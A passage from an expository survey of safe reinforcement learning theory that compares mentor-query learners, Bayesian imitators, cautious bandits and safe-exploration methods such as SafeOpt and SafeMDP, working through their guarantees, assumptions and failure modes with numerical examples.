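The limit on queries also holds only on average, so a single run could exceed it. In an earlier draft by Plaut and colleagues, the learner stops asking once it reaches a cap. If it makes *G* queries on average and the cap is √(*GT*), the cap adds at most √(*G*/*T*) to the difference in survival probability between mentor and learner. This bound goes to zero in the long run, but with 130,000 queries in a million rounds, the cap is about 360,000 and the extra risk could be as high as 36 percentage points. The proof uses a crude inequality, so the actual extra risk is probably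 much lower.

### What if the policy class is wrong?

The learner must know a class that contains the mentor's policy. Otherwise, the familiarity check still offers some protection because it does not depend on the class.

In the earlier example of a drug that is also dangerous in small amounts, the learner assumes a single threshold, but the mentor gives only doses from 0.3 to 0.7. A KWIK learner could give a dose of 0.1 without asking. The learner with a mentor may select a policy that recommends giving 0.1, but it asks first because it has not seen the mentor give a dose near that. The mentor withholds the dose, and the patient is unharmed.

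The error in the class causes extra queries instead. The learner asks again every time dose 0.1 arrives and the selected policy recommends giving it. If such doses are common and no threshold policy fits the mentor well, the number of queries may grow in proportion to *T*.

The safety guarantee also weakens. Each disagreement between the selected policy and the mentor leads either to a query or to a mistake with a risk of at most *Lr*. If the best policy on the list disagrees with the mentor on 1 percent of a million rounds, the learner could make up to 10,000 extra mistakes. With *n* = 1 and *L* = 1, each could add a risk of 0.0001, for a total of 1. The theorem then no longer rules out near-certain catastrophe, although the actual risk will be much smaller if most disagreements lead to queries.

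### Does distance track danger?

The learner doesn't need to know *L*, but the added risk is proportional to it. In the threshold example, *L* = 1 gives a limit of 0.14 for a million rounds. If *L* is 10, the limit is 1.4, which is useless.

The encoding of the inputs can make *L* very large. Suppose the danger rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm. If the encoding records only the size in millimeters, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot are close together although their risks differ greatly. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding would place them far apart. The learner can work without seeing this encoding, as long as it can find out the distance to the nearest stored input with the recommended action.

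That requirement is still demanding. Two patients may match on a hundred measurements, except that one is allergic to penicillin. If the distance gives the allergy little weight, the allergic patient will count as familiar, and the learner may copy a prescription that kills them. To avoid this, whoever designs the distance has to know in advance that the allergy matters, which is part of what the learner was supposed to learn from the mentor.

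Existing methods for detecting *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike those a system has seen before, might supply the distance. Plaut and colleagues say it is an open question whether these methods measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. A detector may reliably detect a blurred image or an unusual scanner but miss a detail that makes a routine action fatal.

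## Does a mentor's protection hold when actions change the future?

The guarantees for a learner with a mentor compare what the two would do on the inputs the learner receives. This comparison is too lenient if the learner's own actions caused those inputs. For example, if the learner drives a car into a ditch, comparing its next actions with what the mentor would do in the ditch ignores the error that put the car there.

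In a *Markov decision process*, the current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a *communicating* process, a learner can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. A *multichain* process may contain several regions that a learner can never leave, and an early action can determine which one it ends up in. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that standard learners that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter.

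Small errors can also build up. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, cite an older result about learners that try to imitate a demonstrator. If such a learner errs at a rate of ε per action in the states the demonstrator visits, then over *T* steps in the states it visits itself, the limit on its errors is $T^2\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the learner makes 0.1 errors on average in the demonstrator's states, but the limit is 10 errors in its own states, because a single error can lead it to states where it errs on every remaining step.

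Plaut and colleagues' 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* therefore uses a stricter comparison. The mentor and the learner start in the same state, and each acts alone for *T* rounds. Regret is the difference between their expected total rewards. If the mentor enters Heaven after one round and the learner enters Hell, the regret is *T* − 1.

### From full feedback to high reward

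Plaut and colleagues reach their result in three steps, or *reductions*. Each one turns a guarantee for an easier problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

1. *From full feedback to queries.* Take any learner that sees the mentor's action after every round. The new learner asks with probability *k*/*T* on each round and updates the old learner only when it asks. Whether it asks does not depend on whether it is about to err, so on average a fraction *k*/*T* of its mistakes fall on rounds with a query. If the old learner makes at most *M* mistakes in *k* rounds, the new one makes at most *MT*/*k* in *T* rounds on average. For the 101 dose thresholds, *M* is 6, so 10,000 queries in a million rounds limit the expected mistakes to 600.
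2. *From queries to avoiding catastrophe.* The learner adds the familiarity check with distance *r*, so each remaining mistake again adds a risk of at most *Lr*. This works with any learner from the previous step, not just one algorithm.
3. *From avoiding catastrophe to high reward.* The algorithm stays the same. If its added risk is at most *R* under every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, its regret in a multichain process is at most (*T* + 1)*R*.

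The settings in the 2026 paper require less help than those of the earlier algorithm but accept more risk. With one number per state and a million rounds, the learner asks about 32,000 times and has an added risk of about 0.03, compared with 100,000 queries and a risk of 0.01 before. (These figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

For the last step, Plaut and colleagues split regret into two parts. Let $s_t$ and $a_t$ be the learner's state and action on round *t*, $s_t^m$ the state the mentor would have reached alone, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. If *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for action *a* in state *s*, the regret is the expected value of

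$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\right]}_{\text{state-based}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)\right]}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

Suppose the mentor would have taken the motorway, but the learner turns onto a back road and a landslide traps it there. The state-based part of the regret compares how the mentor would do on the motorway with how the mentor would do on the back road. The action-based part compares the mentor with the learner on the back road. Nearly all the regret is state-based, because the mentor could not get past the landslide either.

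If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the action-based part is at most the number of rounds on which the learner departs from the mentor's action, or about 32 in the example with a million rounds. To limit the state-based part, Plaut and colleagues measure how far the learner has drifted from the mentor's path. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest amount by which the mentor's probability of being in some set of states on round *t* exceeds the learner's. The state-based regret on that round is at most $\Delta_t$. They prove that $\Delta_t$ never exceeds *R*, so the total over *T* rounds is at most *TR*.

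### Why does avoiding catastrophe in general bring reward?

A delivery robot that never leaves its charging dock will never hit anybody, but it makes no deliveries. The guarantee rules out such a robot if the mentor would leave the dock, because the limit on added risk must hold for every payoff function that fits the assumptions, including ones the designer never considered.

One such function counts the first round as safe only if the robot ends it in the corridor outside the dock. If the mentor would drive into the corridor, staying in the dock has an added risk of 1. A learner whose added risk under this function is at most *R* must reach the corridor almost as often as it would by taking the mentor's action.

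The proof extends this idea to the whole run by choosing a set of states for each round and defining the payoff as the chance that the next state falls in that set. If the transitions satisfy local generalization, so does the resulting payoff function, whichever sets are chosen. The added risk under these functions limits how much the learner's actions can push its path away from the mentor's, which gives $\Delta_t \le R$.

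That inequality also implies that if the mentor never enters a trap, the learner's chance of being in one on the last round is at most *R*. With one number per state and a million rounds, this limit is about 3 percent. On its own, the matching limit on regret, about 32,000, does not distinguish a 3 percent chance of losing nearly everything from a 3 percent loss in every run.

### What does the theorem assume?

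The learner must observe the full state and know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. As before, either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension *d* and the states are smoothed. The smoothing condition now applies to the next state after every action. If there are infinitely many states, this rules out most systems in which the current state and action determine the next state exactly.

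Local generalization now applies to transitions. If the learner uses the mentor's action from a nearby state, the probability of any set of next states can change by at most *L* times the distance between the two states. The mentor may be suboptimal, and the reward need not satisfy this condition.

This assumption is stronger than the earlier version of local generalization. Suppose a mentor passes a tree on the left when approaching slightly left of center, and on the right otherwise. Near the center, both actions are safe, but they take the car to different places. No finite *L* satisfies the assumption if the car can approach arbitrarily close to the center. The earlier version required only that the two actions be about equally safe, while this one requires them to have nearly the same effects.

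Under these assumptions, with *n* numbers per state, the regret grows no faster than

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

ignoring constants. (For a finite Littlestone dimension, *d* is that dimension and the term 1/σ drops out.) The number of queries has the same exponent. The table ignores all the other factors, so its limits apply equally to lost reward and to queries.

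| | *n* = 1 | *n* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 3/4 | 11/12 |
| Limit for a million rounds | 32,000 (3.2%) | 320,000 (32%) |
| Limit for a billion rounds | 5.6 million (0.56%) | 180 million (18%) |
| Rounds needed to reach 1% | 100 million | 10²⁴ |

The other factors loosen the bound further. Even if *d* and *L* are both 1, the logarithm alone keeps the bound on regret for *n* = 5 above *T* until the run passes about 10²⁰ rounds. Regret can't exceed *T*, so the theorem places no useful limit on it in any realistic run. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are only barely sublinear when *n* is large.

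Irreversibility may not be the reason for this exponent. Plaut and colleagues note that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that the learner can recover from every error. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the learner data before it starts could remove the need to cover the whole space with queries.

### Rollouts and delegation

Earlier work proved regret guarantees for multichain processes with finitely many states. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner specifies a policy and requests a *rollout*, a sample of what happens when somebody follows it. For a large class of these processes, regret grows like √*T*, while the number of rollout steps grows like log *T*. Going from a million rounds to a billion therefore raises the limit on rollout steps by half.

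Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound also depends on a parameter of the particular environment. The source of the rollouts matters too, because a policy that might be dangerous has to be tried somewhere safe, such as in an accurate simulator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda doubt that a safe place is always available. Their example is a sales representative who writes to clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients need.

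Kosoy's agent can instead *delegate* a round to an advisor, who acts on its behalf. The agent starts with *N* hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's policy, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than ε in every state.

The agent works in blocks of rounds. At the start of each block, it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes a planned action only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action in that situation. Otherwise, it delegates to the advisor. Because the advisor never enters a trap, an action that passes this check is safe as long as the true hypothesis remains. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below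 a cutoff, which leaves a small chance of discarding the true one.

A discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, so the agent effectively plans over a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Its regret grows like the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations like the 1/4 power. For a horizon of a million rounds, that gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, ignoring the other factors. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can learn to do better than its advisor. An advisor who chose at random among safe actions would be good enough to learn from, though copying that advisor forever could miss much of the available reward.

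But the other factors are large. With 100 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, Kosoy's regret bound is vacuous until the horizon exceeds about 5 × 10¹³ rounds, even if we set the unknown constant to 1. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner with finitely many states can eventually ask about every state, whereas real situations never repeat exactly. That objection does not quite capture the difficulty here, because Kosoy's bound depends on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states.

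### Pessimism about unknown worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the assumption of finitely many states. Its agent assigns a probability to each of a countable set of world-models, whose predictions may depend on the entire history, and updates these probabilities as it observes more. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds β, then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

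An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it can also defer to a mentor. It defers when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor would earn sufficiently more according to models drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

For any event *E* that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory,

$$P(\text{agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}.$$

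Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world, and $c_E$ is the prior probability of a second world divided by $w(\mu)$. This second world is identical to the true one until *E* happens, after which every reward is zero. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart before *E*, so if β is high enough, it keeps considering the second world, in which any action that causes *E* is worthless.

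If $w(\mu)$ and $c_E$ are both 1/1,000, keeping the chance below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻⁸. But the guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, however long, and the designers do not have to describe the event in advance. If the mentor would never cause the event either, it probably never happens.

The theorem covers only the final step, though. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, with heads earning 1 and tails earning ½. However high β is, the agent comes to favor heads, so an observer eventually becomes 99 percent sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. The mentor alone would probably never bring this about. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the mentor may make the toss that finally convinces the observer. A harm that builds up gradually could likewise occur without violating the theorem if the mentor takes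 the last step.

The guarantees for reward and queries are also weaker than a finite regret bound. Eventually, the agent does nearly as well as the mentor would from the agent's current position, or better, and its chance of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. Plaut and colleagues point out that damage the agent has already done doesn't count against it, because the comparison starts from the agent's current position.

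### Imitation with queries

Cohen and colleagues apply similar caution to imitation. Their learner keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator rather than of the world. It takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of its leading models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks for help.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to a driver braking and 0.1 to the driver swerving, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The learner brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.3. It asks less often as the models come to agree.

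Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how probable an event can be under the imitator if it would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout. The result addresses the problem of diverging paths because it compares two complete histories. It doesn't require resets or a finite set of states, but the demonstrator's policy must belong to a known countable class. The probability that the imitator queries the demonstrator goes to zero.

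In a small simulation, the learner recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the human agent. A client would quit once the recommendations gave 100-to-1 evidence that they did not match the client's tastes. Over 32,768 rounds, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the learner asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs. The true model was among those the learner started with, so the simulation did not test what happens when it is missing.

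| Method | What the theorem limits | States | What must include the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | regret against the mentor, and queries | may be infinite | class of mentor policies |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | regret and rollout steps | finite | a suitable class of environments |
| Kosoy | regret against the best policy, and delegations | finite | list of environment and advisor pairs |
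| Cohen and Hutter | chance that the agent first causes a given event | may be infinite | prior over worlds and mentor policies |
| Cohen and colleagues | chance of events unlikely under the demonstrator | may be infinite | prior over demonstrator policies |

### A complete prior or a reliable distance?

When there are infinitely many states, a designer can supply either a prior that includes the truth or a measure of distance between states that reflects differences in danger. If the distance measure gives allergies little weight, the learner may treat an allergic patient as similar to patients without the allergy and prescribe penicillin without asking the mentor.

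The Bayesian imitator does not need a distance. Suppose one of its leading models of the doctor always predicts penicillin for this infection, and another predicts a different drug if the patient is allergic. The models disagree about the allergic patient, so the imitator asks for help. But if no model in its class accounts for allergies, they all predict penicillin, and the imitator makes the same fatal error as the learner with the poor distance.

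A designer can reduce this risk by making the prior broad. Cohen and Hutter suggest including every world that a computer program can simulate, which would make it fairly safe to assume that the true world is included. But a broad prior gives each world very little weight. If the true world has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, as a program 1,000 bits long might, then a 1 percent limit on the chance of causing a given event requires 1 − β to be below about 10⁻³⁰³, even if $c_E$ is 1. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act alone for a while before the agent takes over, which would raise the true world's weight. They admit that computing the posterior remains intractable in general.

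Making the distance sensitive to more measurements may catch the allergy, but it also makes more patients look unfamiliar, and each added dimension worsens the exponents for both regret and queries. It cannot help if nobody recorded the allergy, though a model that uses the whole history might still infer the allergy from the patient's reaction to an earlier drug.

A distance is easier to check than a prior, however. A designer can look for pairs of cases that are close under the distance but in which the mentor acted differently. If swapping the two actions would have been dangerous, the distance is missing something important. The comparable warning sign for a prior is that every model predicts badly, which may not show up until the first allergic patient arrives.

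## Can a learner stay safe with nobody to ask?

A learner without a mentor must find out what is safe from the results of its own actions. In apple tasting, it gets no warning before the first patient is harmed. It has a better chance of staying safe if danger rises gradually.

Liaw and Plaut study a model in which the learner has nobody to ask. Each input is a list of *n* numbers. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The learner sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and gets no feedback when it abstains. Two assumptions help the learner: the reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and committing earns a positive reward at one known input, the origin. The origin represents the kind of case the designers trained the system on, so distance from it measures how unfamiliar an input is.

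### When is caution necessary, and when does it fail?

Liaw and Plaut first show that a learner must take this distance into account. Suppose the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the distance from the origin. A learner that commits on the first round, whatever the input, has an expected regret of at least *L* times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite if the average distance is infinite.

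The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has an infinite average distance. With *L* = 1 and the standard scale, half of all first inputs lie within distance 1, where committing does no harm. But inputs between distances 10 and 100 add about 1.5 points to the expected loss, and each further tenfold range adds about the same, so the expected loss is infinite. Abstaining for a few rounds first doesn't help if the learner then commits regardless of the input. Standard bandit algorithms commit this way because they start by trying every option. With Gaussian inputs, the expected loss from the same first step is small and finite.

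Caution fails if every input is far from the origin. Suppose all inputs in a run of *T* rounds lie at distance *T*, and a fair coin decides whether the reward for committing is 1 − *L*‖*x*‖ or 1 everywhere. The learner can't tell which until it commits. If it ever commits, it has a 50% chance of losing *LT* − 1 points on that round. If it never commits, it has a 50% chance of missing *T* points over the run. With *L* = 1 and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is at least 499.5 whatever the learner does. This bound grows linearly with *T*, so sublinear regret is impossible.

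The inputs in this second example move further away as the horizon grows. If the distribution stays fixed, the share of inputs beyond a steadily growing radius goes to zero, and Liaw and Plaut's algorithm uses this fact.

### The trusted region

The algorithm trusts a ball of radius ln *T* around the origin and abstains on every input outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes, or bins, with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$. Inside the ball, it commits unless

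$$\hat{\mu} + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0.$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average reward from the *k* commits so far in the bin. The margin γ(*k*) allows for statistical error and shrinks like 1/√*k*, and the last term allows for differences between inputs in the same bin. Once the inequality holds, the algorithm abstains permanently in that bin.

With *n* = 1 and a million rounds, the ball extends to a distance of 13.8 and contains about 2,760 bins. Inside the ball, the learner commits to anything that it has not yet shown to be harmful, so its only caution is the limit on the radius. If *L* = 1, the reward inside the ball can't fall below about −14, because it is positive at the origin and drops by at most 1 per unit of distance.

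Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{1-1/(n+2)} + qT,$$

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and *q* is the chance that an input lies outside the ball. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution, but they can be large. With *n* = 1, *L* + σ² = 1 and no other constants, the first term exceeds *T* until the run reaches about 25 million rounds. Always abstaining has a regret of at most *T*, so for shorter runs the theorem doesn't promise any improvement on doing nothing. With *n* = 5, that point comes at about 10⁹⁹ rounds. The second term falls slowly for heavy-tailed inputs. The learner declines 4.6 percent of Cauchy inputs in a million rounds and still declines 3.1 percent in a billion.

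The algorithm does much better in simulations than these limits suggest. Liaw and Plaut tested it on one-dimensional inputs for up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. When the reward was 1 everywhere, both their algorithm and a standard one without caution did well. When the reward was 1 − |*x*|, the standard algorithm did well on Gaussian inputs, which are seldom extreme, but had very large regret on Cauchy inputs. The cautious algorithm learned where to commit in both cases. The problems were synthetic and satisfied the assumptions exactly, and Liaw and Plaut offer them only as an illustration.

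#### Does this limit a count?

The theorem limits the expected total loss, not the number of catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe is a loss of more than 5 points, the reward is 1 − |*x*|, the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the run lasts a million rounds. In each bin where the average loss is above 5, the learner typically commits between one and five times before it rules the bin out. There are more than 1,500 such bins, so the learner causes roughly 3,500 catastrophes. This number grows with the horizon because a longer run has a larger ball and smaller bins.

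Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreparable only relative to a given horizon. A loss of *T* points ruins a run of *T* rounds, but a long enough run could make up for it. In this respect, the model resembles one that includes a penalty for errors in the reward.

A designer who cares only about harm above one threshold could fix the radius instead. With *L* = 1, a learner that never commits beyond distance 10 never takes an action with an average loss above 10. But it declines 6.3 percent of Cauchy inputs forever, and its regret can grow in proportion to *T*.

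Both versions depend on *L*. If the reward really changes by up to 10 points per unit of distance, a commit inside the ball of radius 13.8 may lose 138 points instead of 14. The algorithm would not shrink the ball, because the formula for the radius contains only *T*.

### Growing outward from a known safe set

A fixed ball does not grow when the learner finds a bin to be good. Liaw and Plaut suggest that such a finding could justify trusting the inputs around that bin, and an older family of methods works this way. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, searches for the best setting of a system without trying any setting that falls below a safety threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how SafeOpt starts from settings the designer knows are safe and repeatedly adds others that must also be safe, given a limit on how fast safety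 can change.

Suppose each dose of a drug has a safety margin, such as the gap between a patient's blood pressure and the lowest safe value. A dose is safe if its margin is at least 0. If *L* is the most that the margin can change per unit of dose, then a dose *x*′ with margin *m* certifies every dose *x* for which

$$m - L\,|x - x'| \ge 0.$$

Say the designer knows that dose 20 has a margin of 6 and that *L* is 0.5. Every dose within 12 units of 20 must then be safe, so the learner can give doses from 8 to 32. If the margin really falls by 0.25 per unit, the highest safe dose is 44. The learner tests the highest dose it has certified, measures the margin there, and repeats.

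| Dose tested | Margin | Highest dose now certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 32 |
| 32 | 3 | 38 |
| 38 | 1.5 | 41 |
| 41 | 0.75 | 42.5 |

Each test halves the distance to the highest safe dose, and no patient is harmed. Unlike an apple taster, the learner starts with a safe dose and sees how close each dose came to being harmful.

If measurements can be wrong by up to 0.5, the learner subtracts 0.5 from each margin before applying the rule, and gets no further than dose 42. SafeOpt estimates the margin for each setting with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar values. The model provides a confidence interval, and SafeOpt uses the lower end in place of *m*. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves, for an extension called SafeOpt-MC, that the safe set grows after a finite number of tests unless it can't grow any further.

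The learner may still miss the best setting. If doses from 60 to 70 were also safe and more effective, it would never reach them, because it can't certify a path across the harmful doses in between. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) makes this objection to SafeOpt and avoids the problem with stronger assumptions about the starting set. SafeOpt is designed to find only the best setting it can reach safely.

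#### What if the slope limit is too low?

Suppose the designer believes that the margin changes by at most 0.1 per unit of dose, when it really falls by 0.25 per unit. From the margin of 6 at dose 20, the learner then certifies every dose up to 80 as safe. If it tests dose 80, the true margin is −9, and its first experiment is a catastrophe. A small error can also break the guarantee. With a limit of 0.24, the learner certifies dose 45, which is just above the highest safe dose.

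The learner might notice the error if it first tested a nearby dose. At dose 24, for example, the margin is 5, a drop of 0.25 per unit. But this works only if the slope is already steep at the doses the learner has explored. If the margin stays at 6 up to dose 40 and then drops sharply, every earlier test supports the low limit. Data from the safe set can refute a slope limit but can't show that it holds outside that set.

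A limit that is too high slows the learner but causes no deaths. With *L* = 2.5, ten times the true slope, each test closes only a tenth of the remaining distance to dose 44, so the learner needs 31 tests to come within one unit of it, compared with 5 when *L* is 0.5. A designer who is unsure should therefore choose a high limit.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) modifies SafeOpt so the designer doesn't have to specify a slope limit. The learner treats a setting as safe if the lower end of that setting's confidence interval is above the threshold. The method still relies on an assumption about smoothness, because the model's hyperparameters determine how similar performance should be at nearby settings. If they describe a smoother function than the real one, the intervals are too narrow, and the learner can treat unsafe settings as safe, as it can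 when *L* is too low.

### What if the learner can get stuck?

SafeOpt can test any setting at any time, but a robot has to travel to the place it wants to test and may not be able to come back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A new state must pass three tests before the robot enters it.

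1. The slope rule certifies the state as safe.
2. The robot can reach it in one step from a state that it has already approved.
3. The robot can return from it to the approved set through certified states.

The robot must know where each action leads, and each action must always lead to the same place. Only the safety of the states is unknown. Under these and the smoothness assumptions, Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never enters an unsafe state. So δ limits the chance of even one catastrophe in the whole run, not the chance per step. The robot also explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements.

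Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the area included a crater that it could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version that skipped the third test soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another version that checked for a way back but ignored the slopes eventually drove over the crater's rim.

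The experiment used much less cautious settings than the theorem's, with confidence intervals that extended only 1.4 standard deviations to each side. If the model is right, the true value lies below such an interval about 8 percent of the time, so the theorem doesn't explain why the rover stayed safe. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration, which is harder to do on an unmapped planet.

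### Practising on something similar

The next state may also depend on chance. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The practice is useful because the same step moves the walker in the same way on both ropes.

The designer gives the learner a list of such *analogies*. For any two state-action pairs, the list matches their possible next states and limits how much the probabilities of matched states can differ. This limit is 0 for the two ropes, and would be a small positive number if the practice rope were slightly different. The learner also knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which ones lead to danger later, such as a step that makes the walker lose balance.

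The algorithm plans a route to the goal as if everything uncertain would turn out well. It follows the route only if it can show that every step is safe. Otherwise it tries analogous steps inside its safe set until it can show the route is safe or has to plan another.

Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy also has a polynomial limit. The proof needs several assumptions besides correct analogies:

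- The learner starts in a safe set where it can move around freely.
- It can travel between any two states in a safe set reasonably quickly.
- It knows a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ.
- Whenever a safe action would take it out of its current safe set, every step on some route back closely resembles a step that it can already practise.

The third assumption is necessary because the learner must rule out every dangerous outcome. If τ is 0.01, a possible outcome has less than a 1 percent chance of never appearing in 459 trials. But if the walker actually slips once in 1,000 steps, the assumed τ is ten times too high. A learner that trusts it then has a 63 percent chance of seeing no slip in 459 trials and wrongly concluding that slipping is impossible. A false analogy is similarly dangerous. If it is windy between the buildings but calm near the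 ground, no amount of practice on the low rope will prepare the walker for the high one.

In two simulated games, the learners that respected the safe set never reached an unsafe state. Roderick and colleagues also gave the analogies to three standard learners without safety checks, which reached unsafe states an average of 85, 5,016 and 915 times in one game and 83, 542 and 768 times in the other. The analogies were correct in these games, so the comparison shows how useful correct analogies are, but not how hard it would be to find reliable ones elsewhere.

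### Zero violations from a policy with slack

Learners in constrained Markov decision processes usually break the limit on expected cost while they learn. According to Liaw and Plaut, the methods of Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024) are among those that avoid this with a safe fallback policy. These methods generally assume that the violation on any one round is bounded and that the fallback policy stays below the limit by a known amount, the *slack*. The learner can then use the slack to explore.

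Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per episode, the fallback policy causes 0.02, and no policy causes more than 1. If the learner explores in a fraction *p* of episodes, chosen at random, and otherwise uses the fallback, its expected number of collisions per episode is at most 0.02(1 − *p*) + *p*. This stays within the limit as long as *p* is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 8 percent. The learner therefore obeys the limit from the first episode, without needing cautious episodes to offset dangerous ones. As it learns which other policies are safe, it can use them more often.

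With a fallback cost of 0.092, the slack is only 0.008, and the learner can explore in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. So performance limits for these methods typically get worse in proportion to one over the slack. The guarantee fails if the designer overestimates the slack. For example, a learner that explores in 8 percent of episodes has an expected cost of up to 0.137 if the true cost of its fallback policy is 0.06.

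But "zero violations" means only that the expected cost stays within its limit, so collisions can still happen. The method also can't require zero collisions. A limit of 0 leaves no slack even with a perfect fallback policy, so the learner can never try an action that might cause a collision. The calculation fails if harm has no upper bound, because even a tiny chance of exploring can then push the expected cost over the limit.

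### A finite number of unsafe events

A learner that starts with no safe set, slope limit or fallback can't avoid all harm, but it can stop repeating choices that have caused it. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a learner that chooses repeatedly among *K* options and sees after each choice whether damage occurred. In the strictest version of the problem, an option is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage. The learner picks options at random and permanently drops each one the first time it causes damage. This resembles the apple taster that accepts anything not certain to be bad, except that an unsafe option may appear safe many times before it does harm.

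Castellano and colleagues measure *exposure*, the number of times the learner uses an unsafe option, whether or not damage follows. Each catastrophe removes the option that caused it. An option that causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ on each use takes $1/\mu_a$ uses on average to do so, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over the unsafe options. The number of catastrophes is at most the number of unsafe options, since each option can cause only one before it is removed.

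Suppose 10 of 100 treatments are unsafe and equally risky, and the learner picks uniformly among those that remain.

| Chance of harm per use | Limit on expected exposure | Limit on expected rounds to find all 10 | Most catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,300 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 23,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 2.3 million | 10 |

The limit on catastrophes is unusually robust. It doesn't involve a slope limit, so setting one too low can't invalidate it. With 100 treatments, the learner can cause at most 100 catastrophes, even if the risks change over time, provided that it notices each one. But the learner may stop being useful, because if every treatment has some tiny risk, it will eventually drop them all. The limit is also worthless if a single catastrophe would end everything, because the learner discovers that an option is unsafe only after the damage is done.

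A designer can keep slightly risky options by dropping only those that cause damage more often than a chosen rate. The learner then needs a statistical test, rather than a single bad result, to decide which options to drop. Castellano and colleagues give a limit of about 146 expected uses per unsafe option for a test that tells a 10 percent rate of damage from a 5 percent rate, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly dropping an option at the lower rate. The expected number of uses of unsafe options is still finite, but there is no limit on the number of catastrophes, because the learner may keep an option that harms 5 percent of patients and use it forever.

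#### Damage that comes later

When actions affect future states, a mistake may cause damage several steps later. Castellano and colleagues handle this with a learner that keeps a list of unsafe state-action pairs. It adds a pair if the pair causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already listed. Suppose a car on ice can no longer avoid a wall once the wall is three steps away. After the first crash, the learner lists the action taken just before it. Once the learner has listed every action in that position, it can add the actions that lead there, and continue backwards in the same way.

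With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and no possible transition less likely than ρ, the expected number of trials before the list is complete is at most

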